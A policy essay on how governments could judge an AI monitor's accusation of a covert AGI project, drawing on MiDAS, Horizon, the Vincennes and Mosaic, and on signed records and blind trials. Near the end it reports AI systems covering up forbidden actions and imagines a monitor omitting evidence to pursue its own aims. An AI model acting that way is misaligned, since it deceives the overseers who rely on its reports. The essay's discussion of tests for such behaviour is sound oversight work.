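
Fluent writing could make weak analysis harder to notice. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) describes a study in which researchers rated Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot against official US standards for intelligence analysis. Both models did best on tasks such as presenting a clear and logical argument, but had trouble describing the quality of sources, expressing uncertainty, and separating facts from assumptions. Newer models may do better, but a report with these strengths and weaknesses would be easy to believe even though it was hard to check.

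Asking the AI to explain itself may not help officials judge its accusation. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, studied people who were checking facts that an AI had extracted from documents. Some saw the full document, some saw the relevant passages, and some saw an explanation written by an LLM. The explanations made checking quick, but people who read them trusted the AI too much and missed more of its errors. People who saw the relevant passages also worked quickly, and they judged the answers about as well as those who saw the full document. This suggests that analysts should see the satellite image or sales record behind an AI monitor's accusation before they read any explanation of it.

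Analysts may also influence the machine. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen leading LLMs on artificial data whose correct conclusions were known. The models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change their conclusions when pushed in a particular direction. If a minister's staff keep asking a monitor built on such a model for evidence of B's guilt, it may repeat their own suspicion, which would then carry the authority of a machine.

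Much of an AI's influence could come before anyone reads a conclusion. A CIA official quoted in *Spies adopt AI but doubts arise about its reliability* imagines AI agents sorting the overnight intelligence and highlighting the most important items before an officer's morning coffee. An officer can question a highlighted item, but won't notice a report that the agents left out.

Governments may not know how these tools are affecting their staff. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affected users' judgement. A former senior military official said that safeguards might be missing because the armed forces were introducing AI so quickly. He also said that pressure to find more targets grows as a war goes on, which gives officers less time to question what the software suggests.

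### Michigan's automated fraud findings

A case from the US state of Michigan shows what can happen when an institution acts on a machine's accusation. In October 2013, the state began using software called MiDAS to detect fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. The software compared what claimants had reported with their employers' records. When the two differed, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer used. If no answer came within ten days, the software could find the claimant guilty of fraud and demand repayment with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times the benefits in question. The state then took the money from claimants' wages and tax refunds.

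Many of the differences had innocent causes. Employers reported earnings for a whole quarter, and the software could spread them evenly across the weeks. Someone who had earned all the money before losing their job would then appear to have been working while claiming benefits.

Michigan stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015, after claimants and their lawyers challenged them. The state later reviewed its decisions from the previous two years. The software had decided about 40,000 cases alone, and about 85 per cent of those findings were wrong. Staff had been involved in about 22,600 others, of which about 44 per cent were wrong.

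Cases with human involvement had a much lower error rate, although they may also have differed from the other cases in other ways. Even so, 44 per cent is a very high error rate for cases that a person had handled. Staff who start with a finding of fraud and see no reply from the claimant have little reason to change it. Keeping a human in the process is therefore a weak safeguard unless that person has other evidence and the time to examine it.

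The mistake took far longer to correct than to make. The state began refunding money in 2017. In 2022 it agreed to a $20 million settlement with people whose property it had seized, and a court gave final approval in 2024, more than ten years after the software's first findings.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Britain's Post Office made a similar mistake with a much simpler system. Horizon, accounting software from the Japanese company Fujitsu, recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash should be there. When a branch held less, the Post Office usually treated the difference as lost or stolen by the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Horizon only supplied the figures. The Post Office's investigators examined the shortfalls, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

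From about 1999 to 2015, sub-postmasters were prosecuted over shortfalls shown by the Horizon software, many of which were caused by faults in the software. Dillon reports more than 900 wrongful cases in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*. Many other sub-postmasters paid back money that had never gone missing. The High Court ruled in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned most of the remaining convictions at once.

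Some of the correction is still incomplete. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) separately prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with the Post Office's support. It had not finished reviewing those cases by July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). Rose (2026) reported in *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* that in October an official advisory board on compensation feared that investigations of the lawyers involved could fail because regulators lacked the necessary powers.

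A legal rule made the convictions easier. Until 1999, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* recounts that the Post Office had argued for dropping that requirement. After Parliament repealed it, courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. A sub-postmaster could challenge the presumption by showing that Horizon was faulty, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of faults, and the Post Office did not disclose it.

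The government began reconsidering the presumption in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a request for views on whether the rule was still suitable. In September 2026 the ministry's web page listed the request as closed but gave no outcome, so the presumption appears to remain in force. Computer Weekly quoted the president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, as saying that "we should not assume computers are flawless". He wanted regular reviews of such systems and disclosure of how well they perform.

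PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that the presumption was outdated, especially for AI systems that produce probabilities. The objection is strong, because such a system can run as designed and still give a wrong answer in a known share of cases. So proof that an AI monitor was "working correctly" would not show that its accusation was true.

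No such presumption would bind a government that received a monitor's report, but its ministers could easily assume that the monitor was right without noticing. They might ask B to explain why the monitor was wrong, even though B had never seen its data or software. Iraq faced a similar demand to prove that it had no weapons of mass destruction. The Horizon case suggests that the accuser should first have to disclose the monitor's known faults and past errors, at least to someone free to argue the other side.

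### The crew of the *Vincennes*

The best-known case of too little trust is that of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the airliner was an Iranian fighter diving towards them. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

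The US Navy's investigation gives a slightly different account. The ship's system recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members reported that it was descending, and one of them associated it with a military code that had probably come from another aircraft. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and they launched the missiles only about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously.

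Distrust of machines therefore probably does not explain the crew's error. The ship had correct information, but people who already expected an attack misread it or did not look at it. A cabinet could do the same with a monitor's report. Ministers convinced that B was racing to build AGI might take a finding of "undeclared chips, purpose unknown" as proof, while ministers convinced that B was harmless might dismiss it as a bookkeeping error.

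Fifteen years later, in 2003, American forces made roughly the opposite mistake. Failures in the automatic tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people in friendly aircraft, according to Horowitz and Kahn. The crews normally relied on the automatic settings, so they had little reason to question them. Like the crew of the *Vincennes*, they were under pressure to decide quickly. Time pressure appears to make people fall back on what they already expect or routinely do, which may be to believe the machine or to ignore it.

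### Would a cabinet do better?

A cabinet might have weeks to decide, and ministers could question experts, ask for more satellite images and demand an inspection. The participants in those experiments had 7 seconds to look at an aircraft and could do none of this. They also worked alone, faced no consequences if they were wrong, and used a machine that was right only half the time. The exact rates at which they followed bad advice are therefore almost no help in predicting what a cabinet would do. They may be more useful for predicting the behavior of an analyst who has to clear hundreds of flagged buildings in a shift.

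More time helps only if people use it to look for independent evidence. The Post Office had more than a decade and spent much of it defending Horizon. Michigan could have checked a sample of its findings in a few weeks and discovered that most were wrong, but it used the software for almost two years. In both cases, the institution that made the accusations also controlled the evidence that could disprove them, and would have had to admit a serious failure if the software was faulty. An intelligence agency that had built and promoted an AI monitor would be in a similar position.

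The differences between fraud cases and a covert AGI accusation should make a cabinet more careful. Most people accused of fraud could not afford experts, and their accusers faced few immediate consequences for being wrong. A state such as B has its own scientists, diplomats and armed forces, and a false accusation could lead to a war. But Michigan eventually had tens of thousands of decisions to review, which made the pattern of error obvious, while a government might have to judge a single accusation with nothing to compare it with.

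Overtrust is most likely when the accusation confirms what ministers already suspect about a rival. A long run of correct routine reports would encourage it, as would a summary that gives a single figure and leaves out the underlying data. Fear of blame would too, because officials may expect less blame for acting on a false alarm than for dismissing a true one when there is a written record of the warning. These pressures grow in a crisis, when the people who could check the report are busy.

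Officials are most likely to dismiss the monitor's accusation when believing it would require something dangerous, such as confronting a nuclear power. The first accusation would be especially easy to dismiss because the monitor would have no record of being right about such things. Officials would also have some justification for doubting the monitor if it had recently raised a false alarm, if they could not follow its reasoning, or if a rival state had helped to build it.

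On this evidence, the cabinet would probably be more sceptical than trusting of a first accusation, especially if it knew the accusation came from an AI. Overtrust is more likely among the analysts who use the monitor every day. Ministers would ask for human confirmation, as the officials in the Turing Institute exercise did, but the analysts who provided it might already have read the monitor's conclusion and begun to see the evidence the same way. The cabinet would then mistake one source for two independent ones. A government could guard against this by giving the raw images and records to a separate team, mixed with material from sites known to be innocent, and asking for its judgement before anyone tells it which site the monitor has flagged.

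## Why might other states reject the accusation?

A cabinet that believed its monitor would still need other governments' support, since sanctions against state B would achieve little if B's main trading partners ignored them. Those governments could reject the accusation because the monitor belonged to a rival, because they could not examine its reasoning, because the evidence was secret, or because agreeing would do them too much harm. A government may also give one of these reasons in public while acting on another. Releasing a satellite image might satisfy a government that objects to secrecy, but it won't persuade one that would suffer too much from a quarrel with B.

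### A monitor that belongs to a rival

In the earlier example with invented numbers, an alarm raised the probability that B had a covert AGI project from 2 per cent to 27 per cent. The higher figure assumes that state A reports its monitor's results honestly, which a third state, C, may doubt. Suppose C thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A would accuse B whatever the monitor found. C should then expect A to accuse B 92 per cent of the time if B is guilty and 24 per cent of the time if B is innocent. The likelihood ratio drops from 18 to less than 4, so the accusation raises C's estimate only to about 7 per cent.

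On these numbers, A would gain more by showing that it reports honestly than by improving its sensors. Even a monitor that never made a mistake would barely raise C's estimate, to about 9 per cent, because C's suspicion would limit the likelihood ratio to 5. If A instead kept the original monitor and reduced C's suspicion from 20 to 5 per cent, the estimate would rise to 16 per cent.

A rival's accusation can still be useful as a tip. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had a secret nuclear warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. IAEA inspectors took samples there the next year and found uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain. The agency did not have to trust Israel, because it had evidence from its own samples. Similarly, C could disbelieve A's monitor and still accept what inspectors found at the site.

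### The dispute over Mosaic

Iran was later at the centre of the closest thing so far to an international argument about an AI monitor. It concerned Mosaic, the computer system the IAEA uses in its inspections. According to the IAEA (2018), Mosaic was a €41 million modernisation programme in which 150 of the agency's own staff developed more than 20 applications. Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018) reported that Palantir, an American data-analysis company that began with CIA funding, had adapted its predictive-policing software into a tool at Mosaic's "analytical core". It said the tool maps links between people, places and nuclear material and helps inspectors plan unscheduled visits. Commentators often call the whole system a Palantir product, which is a broader claim than Bloomberg's.

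Some governments were uneasy long before the war. Russia's envoy said the agency's growing powers were justified only if its methods stayed objective, free of politics and clear to member states. A group of non-aligned countries said the agency's credibility was at stake. Andreas Persbo, then head of an organisation that advised governments on verification, told Bloomberg that a false assumption fed into such software could produce false results that its users would come to believe.

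On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's 35-member board of governors found that Iran had not complied with its nuclear obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Within two weeks, commentators claimed that an algorithm had produced the case for war. The Ron Paul Institute's *The key nuclear allegation that started the war* (2025) said that the basis for the board's resolution had "reportedly" come from software called Mosaic, not from any intelligence service. The journalist Kit Klarenberg argued that false data had probably led the software to trigger unjustified inspections.

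Nobody has proved these claims, and the published versions are inconsistent. The Ron Paul Institute's article said that Mosaic had shaped the agency's report of 31 May, while Byline Times' *Palantir’s Double Conflict of Interest in the War Against Iran* (2026) described Mosaic flagging a surge of enriched uranium between 6 and 12 June, after that report was finished. Bloomberg's count of 60 unscheduled inspections in Iran became suspicion of "over 60 Iranian sites" in the Ron Paul Institute's article. PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025), an essay by a former IAEA legal officer, used the word "apparently" when describing Palantir's role in the report. But by March 2026, during a new war with Iran, Byline Times was stating as fact that Palantir had informed the assessments that led to the 2025 strikes.

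There is also a simpler account of where the case against Iran came from. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that the IAEA's report repeated questions the agency had been asking for years, and that Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for attacking. The agency had not accused Iran of building a bomb, and its report found "no credible indication of an ongoing, undeclared structured nuclear programme". Alvira (2026) points out in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that non-compliance has no agreed definition, and that people can easily mistake a finding of it for proof of a secret weapons programme.

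Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, rejected the claims about both the war and the software. He told an Iranian journalist at a press conference on 29 October that he "vigorously" rejected the idea that his report led to a war, according to the UN's record, UNifeed's *UN / IAEA GROSSI PRESSER* (2025). He also said the report contained nothing fundamentally new. A week later he said that "our findings are made by human inspectors, not machines", according to Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons* (2025). According to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the October press conference, he described AI as a tool for filtering and ordering information.

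Grossi's answer is credible but incomplete, because software can influence a finding without making it. The IAEA said in 2018 that Mosaic had increased the number of open-source items it collected each year from tens of thousands to 140 million. At one minute per item, reading them all would take about 1,300 people working full time, so software has to select what most analysts see. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) confirms that the IAEA uses AI to help analyse satellite images and publications when it checks whether states have declared all their nuclear activities.

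Mosaic does much less than an AI monitor would, since it helps people search and doesn't accuse anyone. Yet its use gave critics a way to cast doubt on everything the agency had found, including uranium that inspectors had measured themselves. A body that used an AI monitor could prepare for such criticism by recording, for each finding, which items the AI selected and which measurements people made without it. It could then show whether the finding would hold up without the AI's contribution.

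### The DeepSeek accusation

In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official made an accusation similar to one an AI monitor might report. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quoted the unnamed official as saying that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, which American rules barred from China. The official said the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia, and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips.

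The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. An earlier press report, summarised in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), had also relied on unnamed sources. They said smugglers had installed chips legally in other countries, waited for inspectors to check them, then dismantled and shipped them to China. Outsiders could not tell whether the official was confirming that story with separate evidence or repeating it.

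Nvidia, which had called the smuggling story "farfetched" in December, declined to comment on the official's claim, and DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" and to the politicisation of trade, but did not address whether DeepSeek had the chips. Two former White House officials treated the claim as settled and used it to argue against selling China a less advanced chip, the H200. Washington was debating those sales at the time, so a sceptical government could suspect that the official wanted to influence the debate.

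When DeepSeek released the model, V4, in April, public accounts of the chips used to train it conflicted. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's chips for training. Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoided Nvidia's supply chain entirely, while ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said DeepSeek had still trained it on Nvidia chips. Quartz (2026) said the split between the two makers' chips was unknown.

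Much better evidence appeared in November, from the model itself. Training starts from random numbers, and the type of chip affects their pattern. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes how its researchers recovered traces of these starting numbers from the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that DeepSeek had published. They then searched for the chips that would reproduce them. Both versions of V4 matched Blackwells. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. For the six Chinese models that matched Blackwells, the best evidence was at least 49 standard deviations above chance, while the best accidental match should reach about 8.

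The analysis is strong evidence for one part of the American accusation, that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells. It makes it likely, but not certain, that DeepSeek used them for the whole training run. It can't show where the chips were, and nobody has published evidence for the site in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek might also have used the chips legally. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that American officials were worried about a gap in their own rules that let Chinese companies acquire the chips through foreign subsidiaries.

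Nvidia's position weakened in December. A congressman quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) said that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, had accepted under oath that some of the company's chips had reached China. The questioning was mainly about the cloud company Megaspeed, so the admission makes smuggling in general more credible but adds little evidence about DeepSeek.

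Satellite images might not have settled the matter. Unemployment Labs estimates that training the larger version of V4 took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, or about 5,000 to 6,000 H100-equivalents. If those chips had a site to themselves, it would have used less than 10 megawatts, the level above which open studies reliably recognise data centres. The published weights gave other researchers evidence they could test without trusting the American government. A covert AGI project would be very unlikely to publish its model, so its accuser would need other evidence that outsiders could check.

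### The disclosure dilemma

A government that holds such evidence may have good reason to withhold it. Detailed evidence persuades other states that somebody has broken a rule, but it also reveals how the accuser found out. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the "disclosure dilemma", in a 2019 article of that name and in their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). If state A publishes an order it intercepted from state B to start a secret training run, B learns that A can read its messages and changes its codes. If A publishes only its conclusion, it can keep reading B's messages, but other states have no reason to believe the accusation.

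Carnegie and Carson propose that states give the evidence in confidence to an international body. Its experts check the material against what they already know and publish a conclusion without revealing the source. This works only if the body can recognise a forgery and keep a secret. Their main test case is the IAEA, which became better at protecting intelligence after the 1991 Gulf War. Using records of disclosures to the agency and a set of nuclear proliferation cases, they found that stronger protection led to more intelligence sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

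The finding about sharing follows closely from their argument. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to it, because the Cold War had just ended and the agency was also gaining stronger inspection powers. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge another drawback, that states with good intelligence services gain subtle influence over the body. A can submit evidence about B and keep quiet about an ally doing the same thing. Even if every document A submits is authentic, the body would still get a one-sided picture.

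Confidential evidence can help to persuade other states without making the accused state comply. In February 1993, the United States showed the IAEA's board satellite photographs of two sites in North Korea that appeared to hold hidden nuclear waste. The photographs helped to persuade the board, which called on North Korea to admit inspectors. North Korea, which already knew what was at the sites, refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

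The accused state also has to trust the verification body to keep its secrets. Iranian officials say the IAEA gave Israel information that helped it attack Iran's nuclear sites. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has called these accusations "lies", according to The Jerusalem Post. Even a false suspicion can lead a state to withhold records or close its sites to inspectors. An AI verification body would therefore need to protect information from the accused state as carefully as it protects the accuser's information about that state.

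A might also have to keep the AI monitor's method secret. Suppose the monitor had identified a hidden data centre from the pattern of heat on its roof. If A explained this publicly, B could cover the roof of its next site. Other states would therefore find the accusation hard to examine even if the monitor could produce a perfect explanation, because A might have to withhold that explanation along with the evidence.

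A could sometimes avoid the dilemma by finding a second piece of evidence that it can safely publish. For example, if an intercepted message has led A to a warehouse, A can buy a commercial satellite photograph of the building. The photograph will usually be weaker evidence than the message. If its likelihood ratio is 3, it raises C's estimate from 2 per cent to 6 per cent, while A may be nearly certain. C's doubt and A's frustration could then both be reasonable.

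### A true warning that allies doubted

The United States and Britain had this difficulty before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. From the autumn of 2021 they warned that Russia was preparing a large attack, and released far more intelligence than usual. In early December, American officials gave the press an estimate that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January the British government named a Ukrainian politician it said Moscow was considering as a puppet leader. In February the State Department said that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext. When a reporter asked for the evidence, the department's spokesman replied that his statement was the declassified information.

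Several friendly governments doubted the American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in late January that talk of imminent war was causing panic. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began, and had to leave by road. Thierry Burkhard, who commanded the French armed forces, told Le Monde in March that the Americans had been right. French intelligence had judged that conquering Ukraine would do Russia too much harm and that Moscow had other options.

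Some of Washington's allies doubted its warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine, even though it had briefed them privately in some detail, so neither rivalry nor secrecy fully explains their doubts. Memories of Iraq played a part, but they mainly disagreed about Russia's intent. Commercial satellite images showed the Russian troops, and few governments disputed their presence. France argued, reasonably, that an invasion would harm Russia too much to be rational, and Russia's heavy losses later supported the part about harm. Governments that agreed a warehouse held about 100,000 H100-equivalents could likewise disagree about whether the accused state's leaders would take the risk of building AGI.

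The disclosures may also have changed what Russia did. The fake film never appeared, perhaps because the warning had made it useless, or perhaps because the intelligence was wrong. An accuser can't easily prove which. Similarly, B could stop a training run and move its chips as soon as A made a monitor's accusation public. Inspectors would then find an empty hall, and A would seem to have raised a false alarm.

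Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the disagreement over whether it would attack, and the allies who had doubted the warnings soon joined in severe sanctions. A covert AGI project might involve no comparable public event. If B trained a powerful model and kept it secret, governments could keep disagreeing until B used it.

### When agreeing costs too much

Some governments would reject an accusation that they privately believed. Suppose that state C would lose 5 units by joining sanctions against B, the accused state, and that joining would reduce C's expected loss from B's project by only 4. C would be better off refusing even if it were certain that B was guilty. A small country that depends on trade with B could easily be in this position, because its sanctions would badly hurt its own economy and hardly affect B. It would also hope that larger states would deal with the danger without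 its help.

Such a government would rarely admit its reason, because it would be less embarrassing to say that the monitor was a black box or that A had not shown enough evidence. A could test whether evidence would persuade C by asking, before any accusation, what evidence it would accept. If C kept raising the standard as A met it, providing more evidence would probably be a waste of effort. A would do better to offer C compensation for lost trade, or to ask for something less demanding than sanctions, such as support for an inspection.

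An accusation can also harm the accuser's own interests. *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (CBS News, December 2026) quoted a source who said that smuggling cases had "died inside Commerce", the American department that enforces the export rules. If that is true, other governments could fairly ask why they should take on the burden of punishing a breach that Washington had been slow to investigate.

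### Would joint ownership help?

If A and B owned the monitor together, B could no longer dismiss it as a tool A uses against it. Each side could examine the code and monitor the input data, which would help address the complaint that nobody can follow the monitor's reasoning. C would have less reason to suspect that one government had invented the result.

The benefit could be large even if joint ownership made the monitor worse. Suppose A kept its best intelligence out of the shared system, so that the detection rate fell from 90 to 60 per cent while the false alarm rate stayed at 5 per cent. If C fully trusted the joint body to report honestly, an alarm would raise C's estimate of the probability of a covert project from 2 to 20 per cent. An alarm from A's own monitor would raise it only to 7 per cent. But the joint monitor would miss 40 per cent of covert projects instead of 10 per cent.

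A would probably keep its own monitor alongside the joint one. If A's monitor reported a covert project and the joint one did not, B would cite the joint monitor in its defence, much as opponents of the Iraq war cited the inspectors. As a joint owner, B would also learn what the system could detect, and so how small or well disguised a project would have to be to escape it. B's engineers might try to build in a blind spot, which is one reason for independent technical tests.

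Jointly owned bodies have a mixed record. Iran is a member of the IAEA, but its government still called the agency's report biased. RUSI distinguishes the agency's technical staff, who wrote the report, from its board, where governments vote. Iran had some grounds for calling the board's resolution against it political, since the United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed it and the vote was not unanimous, but RUSI finds Iran's attack on the technical work unconvincing. An AI monitor's owners could separate these roles in the same way by having technical staff publish the findings before any government voted on how to describe them.

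Russia disputed the findings of an investigation that it had helped to create, and used its veto to end it. In 2015 the UN Security Council voted unanimously to set up a joint team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the team concluded that Syria's government was responsible for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, objected that the investigators had not visited the site. It vetoed several attempts to renew the team's mandate, one of them two days before the report came out, and the team ceased to exist in November. If A and B each had a veto over a joint monitor, either could shut it down just before it accused them. They could reduce that risk by agreeing to fund the monitor for many years in advance and to keep it running unless both consent to stop it.

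A more modest arrangement would share the sensors and raw data while each state ran its own monitor. The international network that detects nuclear tests works roughly this way, sending its readings to member states and leaving them to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Governments therefore had a common set of data to consult after an American accusation of a secret test in 2026. A country without its own AI monitor could compare the conclusions of several built by rivals. If A's and B's monitors both found a hidden data centre in the same images, C could largely stop worrying that A had invented it, though both monitors would be wrong if somebody had tampered with the images.

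## How could a government tell whether the monitor is reliable and honest?

Two monitors that agree about a hidden data centre can still both be wrong, and the right test depends on what might have gone wrong. A monitor may make an honest error, or somebody may feed it false data. Its owner or an intruder may tamper with its software or rewrite its reports. Training may also have given the AI goals that its developers did not intend, and it may mislead people to pursue them.

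Nobody has caught an AI monitor protecting a covert project, but AI systems have misbehaved in related ways. Claude and other systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey 2026), an account of research at the AI company Anthropic.

| What goes wrong | Example | Tests that could reveal it |
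|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The monitor mistakes a cryptocurrency mine for an AI data centre | Blind trials, a record of past forecasts, a separately built monitor |
| False data | A rival plants sales records that incriminate state B | Signed sensor records, comparison with unrelated sources |
| Tampering | State A's engineers change the monitor's software so that it accuses B more readily | Repeating the analysis from the raw data with an agreed copy of the software |
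| Aims of its own | The monitor leaves evidence of a project out of its reports | Trials it cannot recognise as trials, a separately built monitor, examination of its internal workings |

A monitor that passed a thousand blind trials could still accuse an innocent state if someone gave it forged records, so a government would need several of these tests.

### Signed records

Data authentication deals with part of the false-data problem. A camera or other sensor calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel of the record. It then signs the hash and the time together with a private key, a secret number stored inside its sealed case. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this sensor signed the record and that the record has not changed since. The public key cannot produce new signatures, so the sensor's owners can safely give it to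 every government.

This last property matters when rivals share data. If A and B used a single secret key for both signing and checking, either could forge a record, and C could not tell which had done it. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, recommended public-key signatures at all critical stations in the network that monitors for nuclear tests. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, by Draelos, recommended that operators also sign the commands they send to the stations, protect the sensors against tampering and keep short-term archives of the data. Somebody also has to create and distribute the keys in a way that every member state can trust, a problem Craft tried to solve in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*. The practice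 is well established, and in April 2026 the network's operator, the CTBTO, ran a course in Vienna to teach station staff how to generate keys and obtain certificates for them.

The sensor also needs protection. A surveillance camera at a nuclear plant may run for three months without an inspector present, so *Containment and Surveillance* (2008) treats devices that reveal tampering as part of authentication. The IAEA has reported using more than 1,400 cameras, 400 other sensors and 23,000 seals worldwide, and its newer cameras have housings designed to show if anyone has opened them.

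Time-stamped records can also be linked so that nobody can change an old one unnoticed. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before it, so if someone alters an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The Stanley Center (2019), an American policy organisation, describes such shared ledgers, in which all participants work from the same data. A could use one to prove that an image of the warehouse existed before its quarrel with B began.

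A valid signature proves where a record came from, but not what it means. A signed infrared image of a hot roof could show a cold store rather than a data centre. Much of the monitor's evidence would also come from sources without trusted sensors, such as customs forms, company accounts and intercepted messages. A signature on a customs form identifies the person who filed it, but that person may have lied about what was in the crate. A government could check the form against something the filer did not control, such as the chip factory's own sales records.

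### Repeating the analysis

If the monitor's owners share the raw data, other governments can check whether the conclusion follows from it. Members of the nuclear test monitoring network can already do this with the readings they receive through its centre in Vienna, as Defense One's *North Korea Is Testing Not Just Bombs* (2017) describes. *Geologisches Jahrbuch Reihe B Heft B105*, a German geological volume, explains that Germany committed to running a national data centre and five of the network's stations. Germany can therefore do its own analysis. A country without such a centre has to rely on outside experts.

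Governments could check the monitor's work by rerunning its software or by having other experts do a fresh analysis. Running an identical copy of the software on the same data would show whether A had altered the result. Because AI models may give somewhat different answers each time, the testers would have to run the copy many times and see whether A's reported figure fell within the normal range. The copy would repeat any honest error, however. A fresh analysis could find such an error, but a difference between the two results would not show which was right.

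A would also have to hand over the evidence its monitor discarded. Otherwise, other governments could correctly repeat the calculation on the 40 items cited against B without ever seeing 400 others that pointed to an ordinary factory.

### How many blind trials are enough?

Blind trials measure honest error most directly. An independent tester chooses sites whose contents are known. Some hold AI data centres, while others are mines, cold stores, factories and ordinary computer halls. The tester writes down the answers and publishes a hash of the list, so that nobody can change it later without being noticed. The monitor then receives data about the sites in the form it normally uses and gives its verdicts. The tester reveals the answers and counts the mistakes only after the monitor has finished.

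Consider a claim that the monitor wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent of innocent sites. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of no false alarm at one innocent site would be 0.99, and at *n* unrelated sites it would be 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance first drops below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. So 299 innocent sites without a single false alarm would support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. Each false alarm raises the number required:

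| False alarms in the trial | Innocent sites needed to support a rate below 1 per cent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

Passing a short trial is weak evidence that a monitor is reliable. A monitor that wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent sites, five times the claimed rate, would still have a 21 per cent chance of getting through 30 of them without a mistake. The long trial often fails good monitors. A monitor with a true rate of 0.5 per cent, half the claimed rate, would have only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 sites without a false alarm. If the testers instead planned for 773 sites and allowed three false alarms, its chance of passing would rise to 46 per cent. They must fix the number of sites and the pass mark beforehand, because an owner who could keep extending the trial until the figures looked good would eventually get a pass by luck.

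The choice of sites matters as much as their number. Clearing 299 car parks is easy for a monitor and gives no evidence of how it would judge cryptocurrency mines. Sites that closely resemble one another also provide less evidence than the formula implies, because one misunderstanding could produce a false alarm at all of them or at none.

Governments could test the monitor's detection rate by asking their own engineers to conceal a few data centres, but each exercise would be expensive. If the monitor found 18 of 20, its detection rate in those conditions would probably lie between 68 and 99 per cent. A state with a real covert project might also conceal it better than the engineers did.

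Having another AI mark the answers would be much cheaper, and some AI companies do this when true answers are scarce. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude assesses its own conversations for signs of misuse. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. The method is useful, as it found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. But the 78 per cent figure measures agreement with the classifier, so a harmful conversation that both systems overlooked would not count as a miss.

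Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when one language model marked a weaker model's answers, it overstated the weaker model's accuracy, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was often larger for models from the same company. The correct answers used to score a monitor's trials should therefore come from people who have been inside the buildings.

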